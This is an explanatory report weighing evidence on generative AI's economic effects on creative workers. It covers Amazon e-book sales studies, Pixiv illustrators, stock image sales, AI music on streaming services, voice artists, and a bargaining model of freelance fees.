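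The timing of the losses is also inconclusive. They have run at around 50,000 a year for most of the four years before Politano's article, although ChatGPT did not exist at the start of that period and AI could do little of the work of making a film for some time afterwards. If AI were the main cause, losses should have started small and grown as the tools improved. Politano reports that they have accelerated in recent months, which is more consistent with AI as a cause. In publishing, newspapers and magazines have been cutting jobs for decades. AI is a more plausible cause of the downturn in graphic design, because employment there had been fairly stable and image generators compete directly with designers. But design accounts for only a small part of the 200,000 jobs lost.

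Some of these jobs have moved to places that the figures don't cover. When a studio shoots a series abroad, a foreign crew gets the work instead of an American one. When viewers switch from a television channel to a self-employed YouTuber, payroll counts show the channel's job cuts but not the YouTuber's work. Industry figures, unlike Makridis's occupational figures, also include a film studio's accountants and leave out an illustrator who works for a toy company.

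Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) offers weak evidence in the other direction. It reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from roughly 10,500 to 11,300. Adobe sells AI tools, so it has an interest in concluding that AI redistributes creative work without replacing people.

A bigger problem is that Adobe's two sets of postings came from different sources. Adobe took the first from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but a policy change at Indeed forced it to use a different supplier, Revelio Labs, for the second. The first set held about 28,000 postings that mentioned creative software and the second about 25,000, so the supposed growth appeared in a smaller set. An 8% rise could come entirely from the change of source or from the time of year. Adobe also notes that postings are not the same as hires.

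### How the findings can all be true

The job categories are broad. "Artist" can mean a muralist or a web designer, and AI may take half of the designer's work without affecting the muralist. AI's effect can also vary within a single occupation. One illustrator in the Nikkei survey said that companies had begun to use AI for generic icons and simple designs. An average for all illustrators combines people who drew those icons with people who paint book covers.

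A lost commission can also be a small part of a year's income. A photographer with 40 similar commissions a year who loses two to AI has lost 5% of her fees, and can truthfully say in a survey that AI took her work. If she then gets three similar commissions from new clients, her income rises, but her answer is still true. So 58% of AOP's respondents could report lost commissions in a year when respondents' income rose by 10%.

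Even a survey that asks about income can imply a fairly small change in the average. Suppose that the League's 9.3% lost 30% of their income each, the middle of their range, and the 2.7% lost 75%. If these people had typical incomes and nobody else gained or lost, average income would fall by:

(0.093 × 30%) + (0.027 × 75%) ≈ 4.8%

A fall of 5% is easy to miss in imprecise data, and the gains that some creators in the Nikkei survey made from AI would shrink it further. The losses would still be disastrous for the 2.7%. The Japanese surveys and Makridis's results could therefore both be right even if AI had affected the two countries in the same way.

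Average earnings can also hide a loss completely, because people who leave a profession drop out of its average. Here is an invented example with six illustrators:

| Illustrator | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| A | £15,000 | Left the trade |
| B | £15,000 | Left the trade |
| C | £30,000 | £24,000 |
| D | £30,000 | £24,000 |
| E | £45,000 | £36,000 |
| F | £45,000 | £36,000 |
| **Average of those working** | **£30,000** | **£30,000** |
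| **Total** | **£180,000** | **£120,000** |

Two of the six illustrators have left, and the four who stayed each earn 20% less. Average income is still £30,000 because the two who left were the lowest earners. Their departure alone would have raised the average to £37,500, but the pay cut brought it back down. Total income from illustration has fallen by a third.

A count of working illustrators would reveal the problem in this example, so the weaker employment growth in some of Makridis's results deserves attention. But such counts are unreliable for freelancers. Payroll data never included A and B if they were self-employed. The household survey does include freelancers, but like Eurostat it classifies people by their main job, and its sample changes each year. If A now works mostly in a café, the data don't show that she used to be an illustrator.

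Statistics based on payrolls are weakest for freelancers, who seem to be harmed more by generative AI than other creative workers. A UK study from the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration found that generative AI disproportionately affected freelancers and the self-employed among its respondents.

Surveys also miss people who leave. A photographer who has given up the business has little reason to keep paying for AOP membership, and once she stops, the AOP's survey won't reach her. In the Nikkei survey, 6% of respondents had decided to stop creative work or were considering it, but the survey was probably much less likely to reach creators who had already stopped. Surveys may therefore understate the harm by missing those hit hardest, though they may also exaggerate it by attracting people with a grievance. To measure how many artists AI has driven out, researchers would need to follow the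 same people from year to year, including those who quit.

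## What have AI-written books done to authors' sales?

AI-written books have probably taken some income from self-published novelists, but much less than the headline numbers suggest. The best evidence comes from two large studies of Amazon's e-book store, which seem to contradict each other. In one, readers gained a little from a large increase in new books, while established authors kept publishing. In the other, revenue per selling book fell by about 54%. Much of the disagreement arises because the first study measured how many books appear and how many people rate them, while the second measured sales. The 54% figure also depends heavily on how the researchers chose their sample.

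Amazon is the obvious place to look for market dilution because it has more than two-thirds of the global e-book market and lets authors publish at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. According to Krass, in *AI-Assisted Writing*, one author, Bill Johns, has listed 445 books written entirely by ChatGPT and tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows. Some of these books have sold no copies.

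### Did releases really triple?

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, the latest revision of their study, report that monthly e-book releases tripled from 2022 to late 2025 and that more than half of the 2025 releases contained AI text. They counted new English-language e-books by searching Amazon for each month and category. They then ran the detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books. The May 2026 version of the study gives totals for whole years, and the last column here follows from the other two:

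| Year | New e-books | Share with detected AI text | Books without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | About 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

Books with detected AI text make up about nine-tenths of the growth since 2022. Non-fiction grew fastest. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many new self-help books. Romance roughly tripled by the same measure.

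Amazon disputes the increase. It told the *New York Times* that its own data showed slower growth but declined to release the data, according to an extract quoted by FlowingData. The researchers' counts are rough, because Amazon's search page rounds large totals to the nearest 10,000 and the method may count a book twice if its author listed it in two categories. A separate count of US self-published titles rose by 39% in 2025, to 3.5 million, according to The Week's *When bots write books*, while Reimers and Waldfogel's total rose by 67%. The two counts cover different books, since many Kindle authors never register for an ISBN, the standard identification number for books.

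If Amazon is right, though, that is worse news for human authors. If only 2 million e-books came out in 2025 and 53% of them contained AI text, then about 0.95 million didn't, over a quarter fewer than in 2022. So either releases grew enormously, or the detector greatly overstates the AI share, or authors who don't use AI have cut back. The first seems most likely, because the growth in releases and the detected AI share rose roughly in step.

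### A worse average and a wider choice

The books with AI text found fewer readers. Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings instead. A book with detected AI text would collect 61% fewer ratings over six years than other books in the same category and month. Books with detected AI text also had worse sales ranks and lower star ratings on average.

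AI books had fewer ratings than other books mostly because weaker authors were more likely to use AI. In eight small categories where the researchers followed authors over time, AI books had 78% fewer ratings than other books in 2025. When the researchers compared books by the same author, the gap was 29%. In these categories, AI appeared in more than 40% of books by authors who debuted after 2022, but in about 10% of books by authors who had published before then.

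Adding many weaker books can still leave readers better off, provided they can find the good ones. For example, a keen reader might enjoy 100 of the 1,000 new novels published in a category each month. If AI adds 2,000 more and she would enjoy only 40 of them, the share she would enjoy falls from 10% to under 5%, so the average book is worse. But there are now 140 novels she would enjoy, and the hundredth-best is better than before because some of the new books rank above the old hundredth-best.

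Reimers and Waldfogel compared book categories whose releases grew at different rates and found no clear gain among the top 200 new books in a category each month. The gains were larger further down the list and levelled off after about the 600th book. AI has so far added some books that people want, but few that are very popular.

Reimers and Waldfogel have lowered their estimate of how much AI books benefit readers. In January 2026, they wrote that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. By May, they put the increase at 7.2% for 2025, up from 0.4% for 2023. In the latest revision, they say that AI books raised it "only modestly".

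Part of the drop comes from a change in what the researchers estimated. The January figure was a long-run projection, made without data on which books contained AI. For the May figure, they compared all of 2025's releases with the same releases minus the AI books. The result ranges from 3.2% if readers see books as close substitutes to 9.8% if they don't.

Even 7% may be too high. The calculation removes every book with AI text without replacing any, although some of those authors would have written their books anyway. It also leaves out older books, which readers could buy instead. "Quality" here means whatever makes people buy a book, so a disappointed buyer who leaves one star counts as much as a delighted one. The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill found an error-riddled AI biography of herself on Amazon, whose supposed author had published nine other books that week. Anyone who bought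 and rated it would have raised its measured quality.

### Fourteen thousand novels and their sales

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram on the full text of a random sample of 14,419 e-books released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the results to daily sales up to June 2026. Nearly all the books were self-published genre fiction, such as romance and thrillers. One of the five biggest publishers supplied the sales data, and publishers may gain from evidence that AI harms book sales.

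Novels with substantial AI text (more than 25% of passages flagged by Pangram) made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of revenue around the time of release. Novels with no flagged passages made up 62.9% of the sample and earned 72.5% of revenue. On average, a novel with substantial AI text earned about half as much as one with no flagged passages, which fits reasonably well with the gap in ratings that Reimers and Waldfogel found.

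However, some AI-heavy novels sold very well. The most successful one brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in a year, before Amazon's cut. AI-heavy novels' share of sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

Other authors make money from volume. Krass describes Coral Hart, who published 200 AI-written romances under 21 pen names in one year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies. That is only 250 copies per novel, but perhaps a good return when each took less than two days to write rather than a year. Of the 385 authors in the sample who released further AI-heavy novels after their first, 287 raised their monthly output.

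In the first quarter of 2026, 19.2 times as many sampled novels sold at least one copy as in the first quarter of 2023, but together they brought in only 8.9 times as much money. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell by:

1 − (8.9 ÷ 19.2) ≈ 54%

### Why the 54% is misleading

The sample contains only novels released since January 2023, so the first quarter covers only novels released that quarter, while the last covers more than three years of releases. If the same number of novels had come out every quarter, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold. It grew 38.3-fold, so releases averaged about three times their starting level. But much of the 19.2-fold growth in the number of novels that sold would have happened without AI.

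Revenue per novel would have fallen too, because novels tend to sell best when they are new. Take a market in which nothing changes. Every quarter 100 novels come out, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $400 in every later one. A sample that starts from zero would look like this:

| | First quarter | Thirteenth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| New novels | 100 | 100 |
| Older novels in the sample | 0 | 1,200 |
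| Total revenue | $100,000 | $580,000 |
| Revenue per selling novel | $1,000 | $446 |

In this example, revenue per selling novel falls by 55%, yet each author earns the same as an author did at the start. Sales of real novels may fall faster or slower than in the example, so it doesn't show how much of the 54% comes from the sample. But all of it could come from the sample, so the figure isn't a sound estimate of what authors have lost.

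### The same 90 days for every novel

Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, which is the best evidence of harm in either study. They compared revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release for novels released in 2023 and 2025. Revenue per selling novel fell in six of eight genre groups. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so poorly selling AI novels lowering the average can't fully explain the decline.

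The decline is probably larger than the sample shows. The sample excludes novels that never reached a sales rank of 1.5 million, and a novel from 2023 had about two more years to reach it than one from 2025. More slow starters from 2023 should therefore have qualified, which would make that year's average launch look weaker.

The timing fits dilution fairly well. Revenue per novel rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, while total releases in Reimers and Waldfogel's counts grew by 5% in 2024 and 67% in 2025. But those counts cover every kind of e-book, not just novels, and two year-to-year changes are weak evidence.

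Both studies rely on Pangram, so they share its errors. It seems to seldom mistake human prose for AI, since it flagged almost none of the nearly 10,000 books from 2020 to 2022 that Reimers and Waldfogel tested. But AI text that it misses could make human authors' earnings appear to fall when they haven't. If 10% of the 2025 novels classified as AI-free were AI novels that earned half as much as the rest, the group's average would be 5% lower without any human author earning less.

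False positives matter less here. A single flagged passage removes a novel from the AI-free group. At Pangram's reported error rate of 0.04%, a human-written novel of 200 passages would have about an 8% chance of being removed this way, if the errors were independent. It would need more than 50 flagged passages to count as AI-heavy. The AI-heavy group seems to include some AI-assisted novels, because the researchers counted every passage that Pangram did not label as human-written.

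Showing that AI caused the decline is harder. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons associational, and a general drop in spending on self-published fiction could also have cut revenue per novel. Their main reply is that AI-free novels in the fantasy, supernatural and horror group, where AI use appeared last and was least common, earned 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. This is evidence against a slump across the whole store, but it comes from one group out of eight, and growing demand for fantasy could also explain the increase.

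They also ranked the sampled novels in each genre every week and looked at which ones held the top 25 places. AI-free novels held about 88% of these places where AI-heavy novels were rarest in the catalogue and about 63% where they were most common. Part of this difference arises because the number of places is fixed. When an AI-heavy novel takes a place, another novel loses it, even if the AI-heavy novel attracts new readers and no other novel sells fewer copies. The ranking also covers only sampled novels, so a book in this top 25 may be far down Amazon's own chart.

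### How large could the loss be?

The revenue shares give a rough upper limit on the sales that AI-heavy novels have taken directly from other novels. If all the money spent on AI-heavy novels would otherwise have gone to the other novels in the sample, those novels lost 11.3% of their launch revenue over the whole period. By the second quarter of 2026, AI-heavy novels had about 20% of sales, so the limit was also about 20%.

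The average loss from this kind of switching is probably smaller. Some people who bought an AI-heavy novel would otherwise have bought a novel published before 2023, which the sample leaves out, or nothing. But the ceiling does not cover every way AI could reduce authors' income. Cheap AI novels may force other authors to lower their prices, and readers tired of searching through bad books may buy fewer of any kind. The ceiling also counts novels with light AI text among those that lost sales to AI-heavy ones, although they had about 19% of sales by then and some may not have been written without AI. A moderate average loss could still be ruinous for authors whose readers switch most easily.

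### How AI novels win readers

Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay a flat fee, so they can try an unknown author without spending more. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that AI-free novels had a smaller lead over AI-heavy ones in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. Measured by share of sales, the gap between the two kinds of genre was 8.5 percentage points, and measured by share of revenue it was 8.4.

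That comparison rests on very few genres because the researchers split eight groups by their use of Kindle Unlimited and dropped the middle ones. They do not claim that the subscription caused the difference. Their revenue figures are also uncertain here, because they multiplied units sold by the consumer price using data that do not separate subscription reading from purchases. If borrowed books count as sales, the figures include payments that nobody made.

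AI novels dilute other authors' income most directly through borrowing, because Amazon pays for borrowed novels from a shared pool. If the pool stays the same size and subscribers spend a tenth of their reading time on AI novels, about a tenth of the money goes to the people who published them. Other authors then get less, even if no subscriber would have bought an AI novel separately. Neither study measured these payments.

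AI-heavy bestsellers also share more of their phrasing with existing books than AI-free ones do. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for expressions of at least five words that appear in at most five books on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such expressions made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy novels, compared with 37.7% in the 50 top-earning AI-free ones. In 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes, the figure was 19.1%.

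The gap in overlap between AI-heavy and AI-free self-published bestsellers is much smaller than the gap between either group and the prize books, so most of the overlap seems to come from the conventions of genre fiction. Among AI-heavy bestsellers, those with more overlap earned more. There was no clear link among AI-free ones, but the difference between the two patterns was only marginally significant. Overlap also doesn't prove copying, because the researchers can't trace a passage to a particular source, and some of the matching books may themselves contain AI text.

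None of the 14,419 novels carried a statement on whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content but does not tell buyers. A reader who wants to avoid AI novels therefore has to judge from the preview, the star rating and the reviews.

Reviews may not help readers much in identifying AI-written books. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction. Reviewers accused the book of being AI-written in only 4.4% of the reviews, but in 35% of those for books about generative AI. The book with the most accusations, which appeared in half of its critical reviews, still had 4.1 stars. Some of these reviewers may have been wrong, since they seemed to use "AI-generated" to mean badly written.

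### More books and less money

The two studies conflict on one point. Reimers and Waldfogel found that books without AI text attracted about as many ratings in 2025 as in earlier years, which is hard to reconcile with falling revenue for AI-free novels. Their data cover travel guides and textbooks as well as novels, so a decline in genre fiction might not show in the total. Ratings also follow sales only loosely, with a correlation of about 0.6 seven months after release in older Amazon data. Because the newest books had been on sale for only a few months, the researchers had to project how many ratings those books would have after six years.

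They also averaged the logarithm of ratings, which gives a bestseller and an obscure book equal weight. The average falls by the same amount whether a novelist with 10,000 readers loses half of them or a novelist with ten readers loses five. Average revenue depends far more on bestsellers. If successful authors lost the most, revenue per novel could fall sharply while this measure of ratings barely changed.

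In the latest revision of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel report that authors who were active before AI are releasing more books and have kept their output of books without AI text stable. This is good evidence against a mass exit of established authors, but their incomes could still have fallen. For example, an author who used to publish two novels a year and earn $10,000 from each might now publish three and earn $6,000 from each. Her output would have risen by half, while her income would have fallen from $20,000 to $18,000. She might even be writing more because each book earns less.

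The researchers also added up releases for all authors who debuted in the same month, so the total would stay the same if one author quit and another used AI to publish twice as often. Output of books without AI text was stable, which makes it less likely that many authors quit, but some could have stopped while others sped up.

Many authors would also keep publishing for some time after their sales fell, and a count of new releases would not show their losses until they stopped. The historical romance novelist Jess Michaels has published 117 novels since 1999 and had ten *USA Today* bestsellers. Her sales have dropped so far that she is considering giving up, according to The Week, and she blames AI-written imitations of her work. Holloway writes in *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books* that the drop came as ChatGPT grew more sophisticated. This timing doesn't prove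 that AI caused the drop.

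## What has happened to illustrators, musicians and voice artists?

AI has displaced human-made pictures more clearly than it has displaced human-made novels or songs. On one large art site and one large image marketplace, people who worked without AI lost attention or sales within months of AI images arriving. Streaming services now receive enormous numbers of AI-generated songs, but few people listen to them.

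### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv, based in Japan, is the world's largest site for art in the style of anime and manga. Viewing is free, and artists earn money by turning viewers into subscribers, book buyers or clients. On 3 October 2022 a US company launched the NovelAI image generator, which could draw in this style for as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. The same prompt could produce a guitarist with a different shirt and guitar each time, which is a problem in a comic because characters have to look the same from panel to panel.

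*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses this contrast in a difference-in-differences study, comparing about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists from April 2021 to March 2023. All of them had posted before the launch, and fewer than 0.5% switched to posting mainly AI images. Most AI images came from newcomers. Illustrators who joined to post AI work each uploaded about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

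After the launch, established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', and their uploads of pictures made without AI fell by 11.3%. Viewers can bookmark a picture to save it to their collection, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics.

The estimate for uploads is more reliable than the one for bookmarks, because the groups' uploads had moved together before October 2022. Bookmarks had already diverged in the two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to an unusually large comics fair that August. Viewers who moved from illustrations to comics would also widen the bookmark gap twice, by reducing bookmarks for illustrations and adding to those for comics.

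But the 10.1% probably leaves out some of the harm, because the researchers kept each artist in the data only until their last post. An illustrator who gave up in December is missing from the January average.

Kim and colleagues also report a larger effect on commercial artists, meaning those whose posts mostly linked to sites where artists sell work. Uploads fell by 14.3% for commercial illustrators relative to commercial comic artists, and by 9.4% for non-commercial illustrators relative to non-commercial comic artists. But commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12% relative to those of non-commercial comic artists. Measured against non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4%. So commercial illustrators cut back less than non-commercial illustrators did, although they may have missed out on growth that commercial comic artists had.

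The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that some less experienced artists used AI for sketches or details, which Pixiv's AI label would not reveal.

This pattern may help explain the larger effect that Lin (2024) found on the art site DeviantArt in *Hiding From Generative AI*. After the site introduced an image generator, digital artists who did not use AI published 21% fewer works there, compared with makers of physical crafts. According to Kim and colleagues, Lin studied artists whose work the site had featured. DeviantArt also made artworks available for AI training by default, so some artists may have stopped posting to protect their work, even if they had lost no viewers.

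### Pokémon, Genshin Impact and the test for competition

Illustrators might have posted less out of anger or fear, rather than because they lost viewers to AI images. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared franchises. Most art on Pixiv shows characters from existing games, comics and shows, and AI users favoured some franchises far more than others. For each franchise, the researchers took the number of AI illustrations newcomers posted per month after the launch and divided it by the number of illustrations posted per month before it. If fans used to post 1,000 pictures a month and newcomers then added 500 AI ones a month, the score is 0.5. Genshin Impact had the highest score, and Detective Conan's was close to zero.

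Illustrators lost more bookmarks in franchises with more AI images. Illustrations in a franchise with a score of 0.5 would have an estimated 45% fewer bookmarks, relative to comics, than those in a franchise with no AI images. The same difference in scores is associated with only about 7% fewer uploads, and that link could be due to chance (p = 0.075). So there is good evidence that AI pictures drew viewers away, but much weaker evidence that this competition made illustrators post less. AI users also chose which franchises to depict, perhaps favouring those with plenty of existing art to train on, and such franchises may differ in other ways.

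Illustrations that established artists made with AI still attracted viewers. In their first three months, they drew about 63 new bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for illustrations made without it. These artists already had followers, so newcomers' AI pictures may have done worse.

Illustrators hardly changed what they drew in response to AI. Among the 15% who had relied most on tags (search labels such as "black hair") that later became popular with AI users, the most affected tags fell from about 20% of their tags to 18%. Illustrators in the franchises with the most AI images also spread their work a little more widely, adding an average of 0.06 franchises a month relative to other illustrators, or about one extra franchise every 17 months. Some of the change in tags may not be a response to AI, since people who use certain tags unusually often in one period tend to move back towards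 the average in the next.

From late October 2022, Pixiv required artists to label AI images, let viewers hide them and ranked them separately from human work, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024). Illustrators lost attention despite these measures, though they might have lost more without them. The study covers only six months after the launch and measures posts and bookmarks, not income.

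### Stock images

Better evidence on sales comes from a stock image marketplace, a site that sells licences to ready-made pictures, for example to a journalist who needs a photograph of someone filling a car with petrol. In December 2022 one of the largest announced that it would accept labelled AI images, but not ones featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each search keyword as a small market and compared 1,445 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks.

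The latest estimates appear in the abstract of a May 2026 talk, Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods*:

| Outcome | Change where the site allowed AI images, relative to where it banned them |
|---|---|
| All new images | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −29% |
| All sales | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −28% |

For every 100 images the site used to sell, it would now sell about 182, with 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. On this rough calculation, about a quarter of AI image sales replaced sales of other images, and the rest were additional. The site gained a great deal, and so did buyers who found a picture they would not have found before. But artists who worked without AI sold over a quarter fewer images, and they could not change their prices in response because the site sets the same price for every image.

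Some of the decline began before the AI images arrived. In the 2025 version of the study, uploads of images made without AI fell by about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the policy taking effect, and were about 20% down afterwards. Some artists may have left in protest or because they expected to lose sales. Or buyers may have started generating generic pictures for themselves elsewhere, which would hurt sellers of tennis-ball pictures more than sellers of Starbucks pictures. In that case, the site's decision to accept AI images would have caused only part of the loss.

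The effect on variety is less certain than the effect on sales. AI images do seem to have added variety, but far less than one would expect from how many there are. Goldberg and Lam used software to turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers, and measured how widely new pictures spread around a keyword's earlier average. Their introduction gives the rise in variety as 28% to 35%, depending on the measure, but their main table shows an increase of 0.005 on an average of 0.081, or about 6%. Among images made without AI, variety fell slightly. According to the 2026 abstract, AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value, while artists working without AI have moved into niches.

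### Half of the uploads, hardly any of the listening

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks, according to its October 2026 announcement, Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays. Up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*.

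Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, reports a similar gap on Apple Music, where a third of new uploads are synthetic but account for less than 0.5% of listening.

One reason for the gap is that AI songs' share of uploads is measured against one day's new music, while their share of plays is measured against the whole catalogue. People spend much of their listening time on music they already know, so AI songs would have a far smaller share of plays than of uploads even if listeners liked them as much as other new songs.

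Making a song with AI also takes little time or money, so uploaders can release thousands without expecting each to find an audience. Many of these songs seem to have no listeners. In July 2026 Deezer said it would delete AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

Fraud increases uploads without requiring any listeners, because fraudsters upload songs and have bots play them to collect royalties. Millions of plays for one unknown song would look suspicious, so it is safer to spread them over thousands of songs, which AI can produce cheaply. If 85% of AI plays are fraudulent, real listening to AI songs is only about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. That fits well with Apple's figure, although the two services may count plays differently.

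Deezer also leaves AI songs out of its recommendations, which must reduce listening, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Apple has chosen to label AI music without hiding or demoting it, according to 爱范儿's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), and AI songs still get very few plays on Apple Music.

Deezer's figures come from its own AI detector, which it licenses to other companies, so Deezer benefits if people see AI music as a serious problem. The detector could also miss some AI songs, in which case AI music's true shares of uploads and plays would be higher.

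AI songs can reach many listeners while making up few of their plays. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026). A listener with one AI song among 500 counts towards that 57%, but AI may account for only 0.2% of her plays.

Musicians do not appear to have reduced their output. In April 2025 Deezer received about 20,000 AI tracks a day, or 18% of uploads, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By January 2026 it was receiving 60,000 a day, or 39%. That leaves about 91,000 other tracks a day in April 2025 and 94,000 in January 2026. As with books, AI has mostly added to the total so far, though some of the other tracks may be undetected AI songs.

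### What AI plays cost other musicians

Most large streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, much as Kindle Unlimited pays authors. Suppose a pool of £1 million covers 100 million plays. Each play earns a penny, so a musician with 10,000 plays receives £100. If AI tracks add 5 million plays and the pool stays the same size, she receives:

£1,000,000 × (10,000 ÷ 105,000,000) ≈ £95.24

She has lost nearly 5% of her income without losing any listeners. Bot plays reduce her income as much as real ones if the service pays for them.

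On Deezer the loss should be much smaller. Deezer doesn't pay for plays that it identifies as fraudulent. If AI tracks had 3% of plays and Deezer identified 85% of those as fraudulent, the rest would take less than 0.5% of the pool, or under 50p of the musician's £100. If Deezer paid for every play, other musicians would lose 3%. They would therefore lose more on services that catch less fraud. AI songs could also enlarge the pool by attracting new subscribers, but there is little sign of that, as so few people listen to them.

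Musicians whose songs are near a payment threshold could lose more. Spotify pays royalties on a track only if it has at least 1,000 plays within a year, according to Relix's *Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report*. A song that would have had 1,020 plays but loses 30 of them to AI music earns nothing from Spotify. At the average rate Relix gives, $0.003 to $0.005 per play, the song would have earned only about $3 to $5, but a musician with many such songs could lose most of her royalties from them.

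Streaming data also leave out commissioned music. If a company generates a jingle for an advert with AI, a composer may lose a fee of several thousand pounds without any change in streaming royalties. This may partly explain why forecasts look so much worse than the figures for plays. Wendel cites a study by CISAC, an international group of royalty-collecting societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. Deezer also took part in the study, which projected that nearly 25% of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028.

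### Voice artists

The large studies of creative work barely cover voice artists. The exposure scores used by Makridis and by Siddiq and Zhang leave out voice and image generators, so neither study can show how much work voice artists have lost in audiobooks, dubbing or advertising.

Small, self-contained and often anonymous writing jobs suffered most on freelance platforms. A voice-over for a short online advert is a similar job, which suggests that illustrators, musicians and voice artists are most likely to lose work of this kind.

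The number of AI-narrated audiobooks would be a poor measure of lost jobs, because a narrator loses a fee only when the author or publisher would otherwise have paid for a human reading. If a narrator would charge £2,000 for a novel that is likely to earn £300 as an audiobook, the author would not have hired her anyway. An AI narration of that novel doesn't take a job from her, though it may compete with her other audiobooks for listeners.

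Dubbing is harder to automate because a voice has to match the timing and emotion of an actor on screen. But software that copies the original actor's voice in another language could replace a whole cast of dubbing actors, which gives studios a reason to use it. How far studios can do this depends partly on performers' contracts.

### Why some work is harder to replace

Comic artists had some protection in 2022 because readers expect a character to look the same in every panel. That protection has probably weakened, since newer image generators are much better at keeping a character consistent. A long comic still requires someone to manage the plot, the layout and dozens of characters, but an artist may now be able to do that with AI-generated panels.

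Work that depends on a real person or event has a more lasting advantage. A newspaper can't use a generated picture as a record of yesterday's protest. On the stock image site, any picture with a recognisable person needs that person's signed permission, which is hard to provide when AI has invented the face. In the 2025 version of Goldberg and Lam's study, uploads of images made without AI fell by about 17% for keywords that mainly showed people and 23% for other keywords. The difference is only weakly significant, and large numbers of AI images entered both kinds of market, so the permission rule offers limited protection at best.

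Live performance is the clearest case, because audiences pay partly to be in the room with the musician. Spotify calls live shows one of the most important sources of income for artists, and its ticketing partners have sold more than $1 billion of tickets, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify says it paid out over $11bn to the music industry*. Live shows are little help to composers of background music who have no fans to sell tickets to.

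A known name protects an artist when buyers want that person's work. Someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball rarely cares who took it, which helps explain why AI images sold so well on the stock site while AI songs found few listeners. Music fans seem to care more. In the eight-country Ipsos survey for Deezer, 54% said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, though 45% would accept the use of AI to produce, mix or master one. But a name offers less protection if buyers can't tell the artist's work from imitations, or are happy with a cheaper imitation.

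## How does AI change what a client will pay?

An illustrator's fee can fall even if her client never uses AI, because a client who has AI as a cheap alternative loses less by refusing her price.

### A fee when AI is the alternative

What a client or worker can fall back on if they fail to agree on a price is called their outside option. A simple bargaining model shows what happens to the fee when the client's outside option improves:

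fee = r + b(V − A − r)

V is what the finished work is worth to the client. A is what an AI version would be worth to the client, minus the cost of the tool and the time spent using it. r is the least the worker will accept, which depends on how long the job takes and what else she could earn in that time. If the client and worker agree, their combined gain is V − A − r. The worker is paid r plus a share, b, of that gain.

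Suppose a book cover is worth £1,000 to a publisher, the illustrator won't paint it for less than £300, and they split the gain equally, so b is 0.5:

| Value of the AI alternative (A) | Gain to share | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £700 | £650 |
| £400 | £300 | £450 |
| £700 | £0 | £300 |
| £800 | None | No deal |

When A rises from zero to £400, the publisher still hires the illustrator and gets the same cover, but pays her £200 less. If A is above £700, the publisher would do better using AI than paying her even her minimum.

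The model leaves out competition from other illustrators. If one of them would paint an equally good cover for £600, the publisher already has an alternative worth £400 after paying the fee, so an AI version worth £400 doesn't change what the publisher will pay. AI lowers the fee only when it beats the client's best other option, so it may have little effect on fees in markets that were already crowded.

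Average fees can also stay the same while a creative worker's income falls. Suppose an illustrator earns £650 from each of three publishers. If AI becomes worth £800 to one of them and nothing to the other two, she loses that publisher's work and a third of her income, but her average fee is still £650. This may be one reason early studies of freelance platforms found fewer contracts but no clear fall in pay per job.

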